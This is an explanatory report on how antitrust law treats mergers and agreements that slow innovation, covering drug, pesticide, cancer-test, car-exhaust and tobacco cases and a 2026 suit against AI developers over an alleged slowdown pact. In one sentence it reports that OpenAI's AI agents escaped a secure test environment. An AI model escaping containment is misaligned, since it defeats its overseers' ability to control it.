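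The gap was larger when the buyer faced few competitors and its own drug's patent had years to run, which is when the buyer would lose the most profit to a new rival. Deals involving overlapping projects also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the authorities. The economists estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer's purpose was to end the project and prevent future competition.

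This makes Thompson's suspicion more plausible in general, since Genzyme's purchase was an overlapping deal below the notification threshold. It does not prove the suspicion about Genzyme, which kept working on Novazyme's technology after the merger. The percentages are inferred from the difference between groups, so they cannot show which buyers meant to end a project. They also may not hold for software or AI, where companies often buy start-ups for their staff.

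The study also can't show what patients lost, since a discontinued project might have become an excellent drug, a near copy of an existing one, or a drug with dangerous side effects. The economists recognized that ending duplicate research can save money and that the prospect of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new companies.

### Less toxic pesticides

On 27 March 2017 the European Commission approved a $130 billion merger between the American chemical companies Dow and DuPont, on condition that DuPont sell much of its pesticide business, along with almost all of its global pesticide research organization. The Commission had found that the merger would raise prices for several existing pesticides, and it also made a broad claim about innovation.

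According to AA Farmer's *Commission clears merger between Dow and DuPont, subject to conditions*, only five companies, including Dow and DuPont, handled every step from discovering a pesticide molecule to selling the product worldwide. Several of the two companies' research projects competed directly. The European Commission said it had specific evidence that the merged company would have spent less on developing new products than the two would have spent separately. Its theory of harm covered both the overlapping projects and innovation across the industry. The Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Mergers* (2017) records that the national officials who advise it on mergers agreed.

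The evidence on the speed of innovation was therefore mostly about research effort. Lower spending makes fewer or later products likely, but it doesn't prove that any particular pesticide would have been late. Muris had warned in the Genzyme case that officials should not treat a fall in research spending as harmful in itself, since a merged company may be avoiding duplicated work.

Unlike the transmissions, pesticides can badly hurt people and wildlife not involved in the sale. The Commission answered that competition would make pesticides safer. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that companies needed to be "pushed to develop products that are ever safer for people" (Fortune, 2017). The Commission also noted that farmers value new products that are less toxic or work better on pests, which can become resistant to older chemicals.

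The FTC had made a similar claim in 2002 about Bayer's purchase of a rival insecticide business. In the complaint, which Sayyed quotes, the FTC credited research competition with "chemicals with reduced risk of harmful environmental and health impacts". To that extent, innovation in this industry was protective, and slowing it would have left people exposed to older, more harmful products for longer. A supporter of differential technological development could therefore have welcomed the FTC's decision.

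But the Commission counted both "less toxic" and "more effective" as innovation, though they are different qualities. A new insecticide might kill resistant insects and also harm bees more than the product it replaces. Farmers who don't keep bees could still want it, so its delay would count as a loss. The Commission did not distinguish between the two kinds of product in its press release. Pesticides need approval before sale, so the officials could reasonably expect another regulator to stop the worst ones.

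A few writers want competition authorities to make such distinctions themselves. Antitrust Chronicle's *Innovation and Competition* (2023) describes an article in which Daniel Hanley argues that many innovations have brought no real social improvement, and that companies have used some of them to weaken workers' rights and people's privacy. He wants enforcers to steer competition toward socially useful innovation. There is no report of anyone making that argument in the Dow and DuPont case.

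FMC, another American chemical company, bought DuPont's research organization later in 2017, in a sale meant to keep five global innovators in business. Such remedies do not always work. Gilbert (2025), in *Merger Enforcement in the High-Tech Economy*, describes a 1995 merger between two companies that were each developing a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe and sometimes fatal diarrhea. The FTC made them transfer one program to a Korean company, but Gilbert found no evidence that the new owner ever tried to develop the vaccine.

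### Cancer tests and the power to slow a rival

Illumina makes the machines that most laboratories use to read DNA. Grail, which Illumina had founded and spun off, developed Galleri, a blood test intended to find many kinds of cancer before symptoms appear. In 2020 Illumina agreed to buy Grail back for about $7 billion.

Illumina and Grail did not compete, so the FTC needed a different theory of harm. Other companies were developing tests similar to Grail's and relied on Illumina's machines. The FTC argued that owning Grail would give Illumina a reason to charge these companies more, give them worse service or delay their access to new equipment. Most of the rival tests were not yet on sale, so the alleged injury was to research. Sayyed describes the concern in such cases as the pace of research rather than its price or cost.

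Illumina also argued that its experience with regulators and insurers would bring Galleri to patients sooner and save lives. An administrative judge at the FTC ruled for Illumina in 2022, but the commissioners overturned his decision in March 2023 and ordered Illumina to sell Grail.

In December 2023, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled partly for the FTC and partly for Illumina. It accepted that companies still developing their tests could form a market, and it found enough evidence to support the FTC's prediction of harm. It also upheld the FTC's rejection of Illumina's claim that the merger would bring faster approval, because Illumina had not adequately proved it.

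However, Illumina had offered its customers long-term contracts guaranteeing supply and fair prices, and the court held that the commissioners had judged this offer too strictly. They had required Illumina to show that the contracts would remove the harm completely, when it needed to show only that they would reduce the harm enough to make a substantial loss of competition unlikely. The court threw out the order and sent the case back. Illumina decided not to continue the case and separated from Grail in June 2024.

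The European Commission had meanwhile prohibited the merger in September 2022, also because it expected Illumina to hold back Grail's rivals. It later fined Illumina €432 million for completing the deal without waiting for permission. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the merger. Grail had no sales in Europe, and the deal was too small for review under EU rules or the rules of the countries that had referred it to the Commission. The Commission withdrew its decisions, so the judges never decided whether the merger threatened innovation.

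A cancer test can hurt the people who take it, through false alarms or treatment for tumors that would never have made them ill, which is a reason to evaluate it carefully before screening millions of people. Illumina and the FTC disputed which arrangement would bring more good tests to patients sooner. Neither built its case on the possibility that the tests might arrive too early.

### From drugs and pesticides to frontier AI

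The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined several deals between AI developers and large technology companies. In 2024 it treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. In March 2025 the CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after finding that Microsoft had influence over the company but had not gained control of it, so it did not assess the partnership's effect on competition. Neither decision required the CMA to take a view on how fast AI should develop, and neither deal combined two leading laboratories.

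If two leading laboratories merged, an official could find most of the support for an objection in the older cases. The GM case shows that an agency can bring a complaint about research capacity, and the Fifth Circuit has accepted a market of mostly unfinished products. Even Muris's strict definition of a race would probably fit laboratories that spend more or release products sooner because a rival is close to overtaking them. Internal documents showing that behavior would be stronger evidence than anything the FTC found at Genzyme.

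The same cases give much weaker support to the view that slower innovation would harm the public. Drugs and pesticides need a regulator's approval before sale, so a competition official can call for faster research and rely on that regulator to keep the most dangerous results off the market. AI models generally reach users without such approval. The companies in these cases also had no reason to argue that an innovation should come later, so there is no ruling against that argument. Gilbert notes that no US court has let a merger go ahead because gains in innovation outweighed higher prices, and companies that defended a merger because it would reduce innovation would have even less precedent.

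The Dow and DuPont decision could hurt the laboratories' defense more than it helps. The Commission was willing to count safety when it thought competition produced it. An official could argue that two laboratories also compete for customers by making their models more reliable and secure, and that a merger would weaken their reason to make the models safer. The laboratories would need evidence that their rivalry mainly speeds up dangerous capabilities, and that it either improves safety by less or reduces it.

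## What has the law done with rivals accused of agreeing to slow a technology?

Two AI laboratories that agree on a pace of development without merging do not need anyone's approval first, but a prosecutor or a customer can sue them later. Few cases have accused rivals of agreeing to slow a technology. The two most important were against carmakers and concerned technology for cleaning exhaust. In September 2026, four chatbot subscribers brought a similar claim against four AI developers.

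### Why a slower pace looks like lower output

An output restriction is an agreement between rivals to produce, develop or release less than they would separately. The leading American case concerns college football on television. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, had a plan that limited how many games could be televised each season and how often any one team could appear. No college could sell its games outside the plan. When a group of football colleges negotiated a better contract with NBC, the NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

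The challengers won in *NCAA v. Board of Regents of the University of Oklahoma* (1984). Justice Stevens, who had also written *Professional Engineers*, reasoned that the colleges were competitors who had agreed to sell fewer television rights than they would have sold separately. That was a limit on output, which the Supreme Court had long treated as a central target of the Sherman Act.

The Court did not apply the per se rule, because colleges cannot play football without agreeing on some things, such as the rules. But it held that a "naked" restriction on output, one that serves no joint product, needs a competitive justification even if the plaintiff has made no detailed study of the market. The NCAA argued that the plan protected ticket sales at games that were not on television. Stevens replied that the NCAA was objecting to having to compete with televised football.

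An agreement on the pace of AI development fits this reasoning fairly well. If three laboratories that each release a new model every six months agreed to release one a year, buyers would get six new models over two years instead of twelve. The average age of each laboratory's newest model would double from three months to six.

The comparison is imperfect because televised games can be counted, while nobody can observe how fast a laboratory would have moved without the agreement. The Supreme Court has also said that judges should have considerable experience with a type of restraint before they condemn it without hearing a defense. They have plenty with price fixing and production quotas, but very little with agreements about the speed of research. A judge might therefore use the quick look or the full rule of reason instead.

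Legislators have treated cooperation on research more leniently than cooperation on prices, but they have been wary of agreements that limit research. In the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, the U.S. Congress exempted joint research ventures from the per se rule. The exemption generally does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to stop them from misusing each other's secrets. The EU's 2023 exemption for joint research has a similar limit. Companies lose it if they restrict each other's independent work in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint project ends. Two laboratories could therefore use these laws to study a model's dangers together, but the laws would give them little protection if they also agreed to stop building stronger models on their own.

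### Why the EU treaty mentions technical development

Article 101(1)(b) of the EU treaty expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development," so European enforcers do not need an analogy with football. The phrase appeared in the 1951 treaty that placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under common rules, and the same countries repeated it in the Treaty of Rome in 1957.

Steelmakers were an obvious target in 1951. From 1926, producers in Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar had shared out production by quota. Under a quota, a company with a better furnace can still cut its costs and demand a larger share at the next negotiation. Members who want their cartel to last therefore have a reason to control investment and technology too. In an industry like steel, a new plant or process also accounts for a large part of future output, so a ban that covered only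 current production would have been easy to get around.

In the 1920s the main light bulb manufacturers formed the Phoebus cartel, which set a standard life of 1,000 hours for household bulbs and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long. Longer-lasting bulbs would have reduced sales, but they tended to be dimmer or to use more electricity for the same light. British officials who investigated in 1951 thought 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise. A cartel's technical limit may therefore sometimes suit buyers, though they would have had more reason to trust this one if competing manufacturers had chosen it independently.

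Article 101 also does not require enforcers to prove that an agreement had any effect if its "object", judged from its content and context, is to restrict competition. The article's exemption covers agreements that promote technical or economic progress, as long as consumers share the benefit. The treaty therefore contains the presumption in favor of innovation, because it treats technical progress as a reason to allow an agreement and a limit on technical development as a reason to forbid one.

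### American carmakers and smog

By the early 1950s, scientists in Los Angeles had traced much of the city's smog to cars. Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, began writing to the heads of the car companies in 1953 to ask what they were doing about it. The companies replied that they were working on the problem together through their trade association. In 1955 they signed an agreement to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other royalties.

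The US Justice Department came to believe that the carmakers were cooperating to slow the technology down. On 10 January 1969 it sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under section 1 of the Sherman Act. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* is the closest American precedent for a case about the pace of technology, because the complaint was about delay rather than prices.

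The department alleged that since 1953 the companies had agreed not to compete in developing, making or installing pollution controls, or in buying patents on them. According to the complaint, they had agreed to install new devices only on a common date, so that no company would get ahead, and to restrict publicity about their research. They had also allegedly agreed on specific delays:

- In 1961 they postponed the nationwide installation of a device that returns leaking crankcase gases to the engine to be burned. They could have fitted it to 1962 models but waited for the 1963 models.
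- In 1962 and 1963 they put off an improved version of that device.
- In 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although they could have done so a year earlier.

California law gave the carmakers a reason to move at the same pace. A 1960 statute let the state require pollution controls on new cars once its officials had approved two workable devices, so one company's invention could help impose a new cost on the whole industry. That is roughly what happened in June 1964, when officials approved four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers. Within a few months the carmakers announced that they could equip their 1966 models with controls after all. This quick change is good evidence that the technology was closer to ready than they had said, but it does not prove that they had agreed to hide it.

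A grand jury had spent more than a year on the evidence, but the department chose a civil suit over criminal charges. It settled in September 1969 without having to prove its case, and the companies admitted nothing. A judge approved the settlement the following month as a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to without a trial.

The decree prohibited the companies from conspiring to restrain the development, manufacture or installation of pollution controls. They had to end the patent agreement, license the patents it covered to anyone without royalties, and stop exchanging confidential technical information about these controls. The decree also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards, because the carmakers had allegedly told regulators the same story to delay California's rules. It did not order anyone to install a device by a particular date, but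 in 1970 the U.S. Congress required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars.

Several cities and states wanted to recover damages, and they objected to the settlement because a consent decree reached before any testimony does not count as evidence of guilt in later suits. Private plaintiffs sued anyway, including farmers who said that smog had ruined their crops. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the farmers could not recover damages under the antitrust laws because the alleged conspiracy had suppressed competition in pollution controls, which the farmers neither bought nor sold.

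Pollution controls mainly help the people who breathe the air, and drivers get almost none of the benefit of cleaner exhaust from their own cars. Oddly, as the ruling shows, the Justice Department had brought a case that could protect millions of bystanders under a law that treated lost competition as the injury and gave bystanders no claim.

### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. From about 2009, carmakers reduced these gases by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike.

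Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, discussed this problem at regular technical meetings. The European Commission found that between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014 they had agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should travel between refills, and how much AdBlue it would be expected to use on average, and that they had also exchanged sensitive information. Each company could therefore be confident that the others would not try to win customers with cars that cleaned their exhaust better than the law required.

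On 8 July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies admitted their part in exchange for lower fines.

The Commission described the decision as its first against a cartel based solely on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets. It cut the fines by 20% because the theory was new. *Car Emissions* is a better precedent than the smog case, which ended in a settlement without any finding. But the companies admitted taking part, so no court tested the theory on appeal.

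The carmakers' offense was agreeing not to compete to reduce emissions below the legal limit. They had not broken emission limits by making this agreement, and the Commission did not accuse them of agreeing to cheat in emission tests. Volkswagen had cheated in such tests, but on its own. Rivals therefore may not agree to do only the minimum a regulator requires. By the same reasoning, if a government required certain safety tests for AI models, laboratories could not agree to do only those tests.

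Volkswagen objected that the companies had never carried out what they discussed, so no customer had lost anything. This did not help its case, because the European Commission treated the agreement as restrictive by object and did not need to show that any car had polluted more as a result. The objection would have carried more weight in an American damages suit.

The Commission accepted some of the engineers' cooperation. It told the companies that they had been free to standardize the opening for filling the tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop dosing software. These projects made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company's cars could clean their exhaust.

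In April 2025 the Commission applied similar reasoning to recycling. It fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association a total of about €458 million, partly because companies had agreed not to advertise how much of their cars could be recycled or how much recycled material the cars contained. Here too, manufacturers had agreed not to compete on an environmental quality that some customers might have paid for.

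### The technology the carmakers held back was protective

Cleaner exhaust lowers a risk that cars create, so the devices in both exhaust cases were protective technologies. A supporter of differential technological development would therefore have condemned both agreements at least as strongly as an antitrust enforcer would.

The European Commission described clean exhaust as a feature on which carmakers should compete for customers. A supporter of differential technological development would have pointed to the people breathing the exhaust, whether or not they ever bought a car. Both reasons led to the same result because competition and public safety favored the same product.

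Suppose instead that the carmakers had agreed to hold back a faster engine that produced twice as much pollution. Drivers might well have wanted that engine. The agreement would still have restricted technical development, and a prosecutor could have described it in nearly the same words. But a supporter of differential technological development would have approved of the delay. The exhaust cases don't help that supporter, because nobody in them argued that the missing technology was harmful. They also do little for the prosecutor beyond establishing that an agreement on technology can break the law even if it doesn't involve prices.

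Frontier AI is harder to classify than an exhaust device. A model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software can help the hospital repair them and help a criminal break in. An agreement to develop all such models more slowly would delay both the protection and the danger. How the principle applies would then depend on which the delay affected more, and a court could not learn that from either exhaust case.

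### The suit against AI developers

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four paying chatbot subscribers ask a federal court to apply the law of output restrictions to AI. They filed the suit on 18 September 2026 in the Northern District of California against Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent a nationwide class of paid subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

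The complaint contains a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Levine (2026) describes it in detail in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. The plaintiffs argue that competitors who agree to slow the improvement of their products restrain both output and quality, which courts have condemned for more than a century.

Price-fixing plaintiffs usually have to uncover a secret agreement, but these plaintiffs say the defendants made theirs in the open, mostly within one day. On the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the pace of AI progress. In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat the essay as the offer and emphasize a passage in which Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

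The alleged acceptances followed quickly. Within about an hour, Musk reposted the proposal and added "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later, according to the complaint, Altman added that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

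The plaintiffs also describe private contacts, citing a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July and a remark on 15 September by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lehane confirmed OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan also notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. All of its facts come from executives' public statements and press reports.

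The subscribers argue that they pay for access to a company's best models and to continuing improvements, so if companies agree to slow those improvements and the monthly price stays the same, subscribers get less for their money. In the complaint, they call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They want a jury to award three times their losses, as the Clayton Act allows, and they want an injunction against the agreement.

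Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs oppose a "shortcut" in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, and they accept the companies' right to ask for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

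Stan points out that the complaint also does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Rowley and the executives he is suing seem to agree that the technology is dangerous, but they disagree about who should be allowed to slow it. That issue also decided the engineers' case.

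By 3 October all four companies had received the complaint, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court had not certified a class, and had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

### Did the companies agree to anything?

Under Section 1, plaintiffs must show that the companies consciously committed themselves to a common plan. A court can infer that commitment from an invitation and what follows it, even without a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients in each letter, and asked them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum ticket price for later showings of major films. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court held that each had joined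 a conspiracy, since each knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan depended on all of them taking part.

A public essay that describes an industry-wide plan resembles that letter. Making the plan public is no defense either. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in *Buist*, allowed a case against oil companies to continue partly because the companies had publicly announced price changes in ways that seemed to serve mainly as signals to one another.

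But the distributors changed their contracts and the oil companies changed their prices, while the subscribers can so far point mostly to statements, some of them weak evidence. In his post, Musk endorsed an opinion but promised nothing. Levine describes private contacts involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but does not mention SpaceXAI as taking part. Hassabis's comments can be read as support for a policy. Altman's are the most damaging because he committed OpenAI to a step, though a first step toward building trust or sharing safety tests would not necessarily slow development.

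The plaintiffs will also have to deal with *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone customers accused regional companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint quoted a chief executive who had publicly suggested that competing in a neighbor's territory would not be right. The Supreme Court still rejected the suit, because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand and the complaint did not contain enough facts to suggest an agreement. The *Buist* plaintiffs' allegations are stronger because they include a proposal, replies to it and meetings.

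The alleged pact is also vaguer than those in the exhaust cases. The American carmakers had allegedly chosen model years, and the German carmakers had agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, so each company could check whether the others were complying. "Slower than it otherwise could be" specifies no rate, date or way to detect cheating. A court can find an agreement even if its details are unfinished, but a company that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to keep such a promise.

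Amodei had written that the government might need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption. The complaint cites this exchange as proof that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. Amodei's remark could equally mean he thought the real coordination could not begin until the government allowed it. Altman's reply is harder to interpret innocently, but its meaning depends on what OpenAI did afterward.

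The companies can also invoke a doctrine named after *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which allows rivals to jointly ask the government for rules that would reduce competition among them. The doctrine protects a statement that high-ranking employees of several laboratories had signed in July, asking the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs may still be able to show the statement to a jury as background, because the Supreme Court has allowed judges to admit such evidence where it helps explain the purpose of other conduct.

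In the July statement, the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which could hurt the companies more than the request does. In February, Anthropic had already dropped a commitment to delay some potentially dangerous research by itself if it believed that it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Courts treat conduct as a sign of conspiracy if it would make no business sense for a company acting alone. If all four companies did slow down soon after saying that competition made it hard to do so alone, an agreement would be the natural explanation.

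The same evidence makes the plaintiffs' alternative, that each company can slow down on its own, look less practical. The law does allow this, but a company that expects to lose customers and staff to faster rivals may not do it. The plaintiffs see that pressure as competition working as it should, while someone who thinks the next model is dangerous would see it as the reason to want an agreement.

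### Did anything slow down, and did subscribers lose by it?

The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that no effect has yet appeared in the products. The alleged agreement was less than a week old when they sued, and companies take months to develop a model. But the plaintiffs argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

If the per se rule applied, a federal prosecutor would not have to prove that the agreement slowed the technology. An agreement to fix prices is illegal even if it fails, and the same logic could cover an agreement on pace. Private plaintiffs who want damages must have suffered an injury to their "business or property", so they could recover nothing if the agreement never slowed a model. An injunction is easier to get, because the Clayton Act allows one against a threatened loss.

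Even a visible slowdown would be difficult to explain. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had escaped from a secure test environment. Under the plaintiffs' own theory, OpenAI could lawfully decide to pause by itself. A later model might also be delayed because chips were scarce or an experiment had failed. The FTC's commissioners had the same difficulty explaining the delay of Genzyme's second drug.

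Internal records would be the best evidence. If a company's plans on 11 September showed a release in January, and managers moved it to April after meeting with competitors, the plaintiffs would have a strong case. They would have almost no case if the plans did not change, or changed only after a failed safety test. Plaintiffs can obtain such records only if the judge first finds their complaint plausible enough to proceed.

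Suppose subscribers could prove a three-month delay, and that competition would have given each of them a model worth $4 a month more for the same price. Each would have lost $12, which the court would triple to $36, making the award $360 million for 10 million subscribers. Courts accept a reasonable estimate of the amount once a plaintiff has proved that some loss occurred. But the length of the delay and the $4 both depend on what would have happened without the agreement, and if either is zero, there is no award.

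The subscribers have some advantages. They bought directly from the companies they are suing, so they avoid the federal rule that usually prevents indirect buyers from recovering damages. Antitrust law is also meant to prevent harms like getting a worse product at the same price, unlike the farmers' ruined crops. The companies could argue that disappointed subscribers were free to cancel, but that defense is weak if all the leading alternatives had slowed down too.

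A nationwide class makes injury harder to prove. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may barely notice a three-month delay, while a programmer might lose a lot. The four companies' subscribers also bought different products, which might have improved at different rates. The plaintiffs would need a way to show injury across the class without questioning each subscriber.

As in merger review, the calculation leaves out people who do not buy the product. A hospital's gain from having three more months to repair its systems would not reduce the $12. Whether the companies could cite that gain as a defense to the claim itself is a separate legal question.

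An injunction would probably resemble the 1969 decree. It could forbid the companies to agree on a pace or exchange plans for future models, while leaving them free to lobby the government and publish safety research. It could not readily order any of them to develop AI faster. If all four separately decided that the next model was too dangerous to release, the subscribers would wait just as long for it as they would under an agreement, but they would have no claim.

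## How does antitrust treat products and inventions that hurt people?

Antitrust lawyers were arguing about harmful products long before AI, mostly because of cigarettes. Suppose the main cigarette companies secretly agree to charge a dollar more per pack, and some smokers quit and some teenagers never start. Courts would condemn the agreement under the per se rule without considering the lives it had saved. In a 2005 article, *Harmful Output in the Antitrust Domain*, the law professor Daniel Crane questioned whether antitrust law should try to prevent that drop in smoking.

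### Cigarettes and beer

According to Newman's *The Output-Welfare Fallacy* (2022), Crane's view is that antitrust should not blindly seek more output in "net-harm" industries such as tobacco. The usual objection to a cartel is that it prices out people who value the product at more than it costs to make. But people priced out of cigarettes may live longer. Their willingness to pay is also poor evidence of what smoking is worth to them, because nicotine is addictive and most smokers start young.

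Smoking mostly harms smokers, who are the buyers, so a judge could find that the cartel had helped some consumers without counting benefits to anyone outside the market. But people who kept smoking would pay more and get nothing in return, and the companies would keep the extra money.

Courts have not addressed Crane's question. In one case, several hundred cigarette wholesalers accused the leading manufacturers of fixing prices from 1993 to 2000. A federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturers in 2003 because the evidence did not show an agreement. The effect of higher prices on smokers' health was not at issue.

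Antitrust officials faced the question more directly in 1997. That June, the largest cigarette companies, most state attorneys general and a group of trial lawyers agreed on a national settlement of tobacco lawsuits. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer 1998) describes the lawsuits as being settled largely in return for higher cigarette taxes. Higher prices were part of the plan to reduce youth smoking. The companies also wanted immunity from the antitrust laws, and the FTC objected strongly. With immunity, the companies might agree to raise prices by more than they owed under the settlement and keep the difference. Congress never passed the legislation that the deal required.

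*Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads* (Hemel, 2017) extended the question to beer, sugary drinks and fossil fuels. In 2016 the Justice Department let Anheuser-Busch InBev buy SABMiller only after the brewer agreed to sell SABMiller's entire American business. The department had warned of higher prices, fewer choices and "less innovative products". Hemel cites an estimate that each six-pack sold in 1998 cost other people about $3.49 through car crashes, health care and lost productivity.

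Hemel uses a simple beer market to show how a monopoly could help. Each beer costs 2 to make, and the number that people buy is 10 minus the price. Competing brewers would charge 2 and sell 8 beers, while a monopolist would make the most profit by charging 6 and selling 4. The table shows the combined gain to buyers and sellers, minus the harm to everyone else.

| Harm to others per beer | Competition | Monopoly |
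|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 24 |
| 1 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |

Monopoly is better for society when each beer causes more than 2 in harm to others. Buyers gain 32 under competition and 8 under monopoly regardless of that harm, so a judge who considers only buyers will always prefer competition.

A tax of 4 per beer would raise the price and cut sales as much as the monopoly does, but the government would collect the 16 that the monopolist would otherwise keep as profit. Hemel agrees that a tax is better. His proposal is for cases where legislators refuse to pass one, and he considers eight objections to it. Officials might not know which products are harmful enough, or how much market power would bring sales down to the right level. A monopolist could spend its profits on lobbying against a future tax. The merger would be hard to undo if someone later invented a safer version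 of the product. And the prospect of monopoly profits might encourage companies to invent new harmful products, which seems a particular danger in industries where products change quickly.

Hemel still tentatively concludes that officials should relax enforcement in some of these markets. Wood, Gallasch and colleagues also want competition law to take account of health, but they blame weak enforcement for helping the makers of tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food to increase demand. These positions conflict because market power raises prices, which reduces consumption, but also gives companies more money for advertising and lobbying, which can increase consumption. Which effect is larger may differ from one product to another.

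Agencies have so far treated harmful products like any others. When two tobacco companies, Reynolds American and Lorillard, merged in 2015, the FTC made Reynolds sell four cigarette brands to reduce the risk of a price increase.

### Altria, JUUL and teenage vaping

In December 2018 Altria, the largest American tobacco company, paid $12.8 billion for 35% of JUUL Labs, the leading maker of e-cigarettes. Over the previous two months, Altria had taken its own e-cigarettes off the market. The FTC sued in April 2020, alleging that Altria had agreed to stop competing in exchange for its stake. It also alleged that consumers had lost Altria's work on new products as well as its existing ones.

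Altria gave a health reason for part of its withdrawal, saying it had removed its pod products, which use small replaceable cartridges, because of concern about teenagers vaping. According to the transcript of the FTC's *Oral Argument Before the Commission* (2022), the agency's staff lawyer called this a pretext, saying Altria was then negotiating to invest in JUUL, whose pods were "the public face of the youth vaping epidemic". Altria's lawyer answered that managers had decided to remove the pods after a letter from the FDA, when they were not negotiating with JUUL and the products were failing anyway.

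That dispute was about Altria's motive, not about whether teenagers were better off with fewer e-cigarettes on sale. The motive mattered because a genuine reason of Altria's own would suggest that there was no agreement. The staff lawyer mentioned a federal ban on flavors and a higher minimum age for buying nicotine, but only because they made it harder to measure the deal's effect on the market.

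In February 2022 an FTC administrative judge dismissed the charges, finding that the market had become more competitive after the deal, with lower prices and higher output. Those changes are not obviously good for public health when the product is addictive, but the judge had to decide only whether competition had suffered.

The staff appealed. Altria gave up its stake in March 2023, and that June the FTC dismissed the case and set aside the judge's decision, which is therefore no longer precedent. In the FTC's *Order to Return Case to Adjudication, Vacate Initial Decision, and Dismiss Complaint* (2023), the commissioners wrote that the staff could have used the per se rule to challenge the alleged agreement to leave the market. They also criticized the judge for giving little or no weight to the research that Altria had abandoned, on which it had been spending perhaps $100 million a year.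 In their view, losing that research harmed competition even though it had not yet produced anything to sell.

The commissioners did not discuss whether new e-cigarettes would have been good for people. They noted that the FDA had refused to authorize JUUL's products and then suspended its refusal, but treated this as a sign that the market might change.

An analysis of health effects might not have favored Altria. E-cigarettes can addict teenagers, but they can also help adults quit smoking. Filter's *Altria Can Keep Its Stake in Juul, Judge Rules* quotes David Sweanor, a specialist in health law, who feared that Altria might use its stake to limit vaping and protect its cigarette sales. If he was right, the FTC was defending a technology that protects health, without having to argue that it does. The FDA does consider the effects on both teenagers and adult smokers, and in July 2025 it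 authorized JUUL's tobacco and menthol products.

The case may also matter to the chatbot subscribers. The commissioners pointed out that a judge in the Northern District of California, where *Buist* is pending, had allowed private plaintiffs to proceed with a per se claim over Altria's exit. But Altria had allegedly abandoned a whole market in return for a share of its rival, a much clearer bargain than a general promise to develop AI more slowly.

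### Does more output mean more welfare?

Newman's article attacks the use of output as a measure of welfare, an approach the administrative judge partly took. Newman wrote it as a law professor before joining the FTC, where his name headed the staff's brief in the JUUL case, *Complaint Counsel's Appeal of the Initial Decision* (2022).

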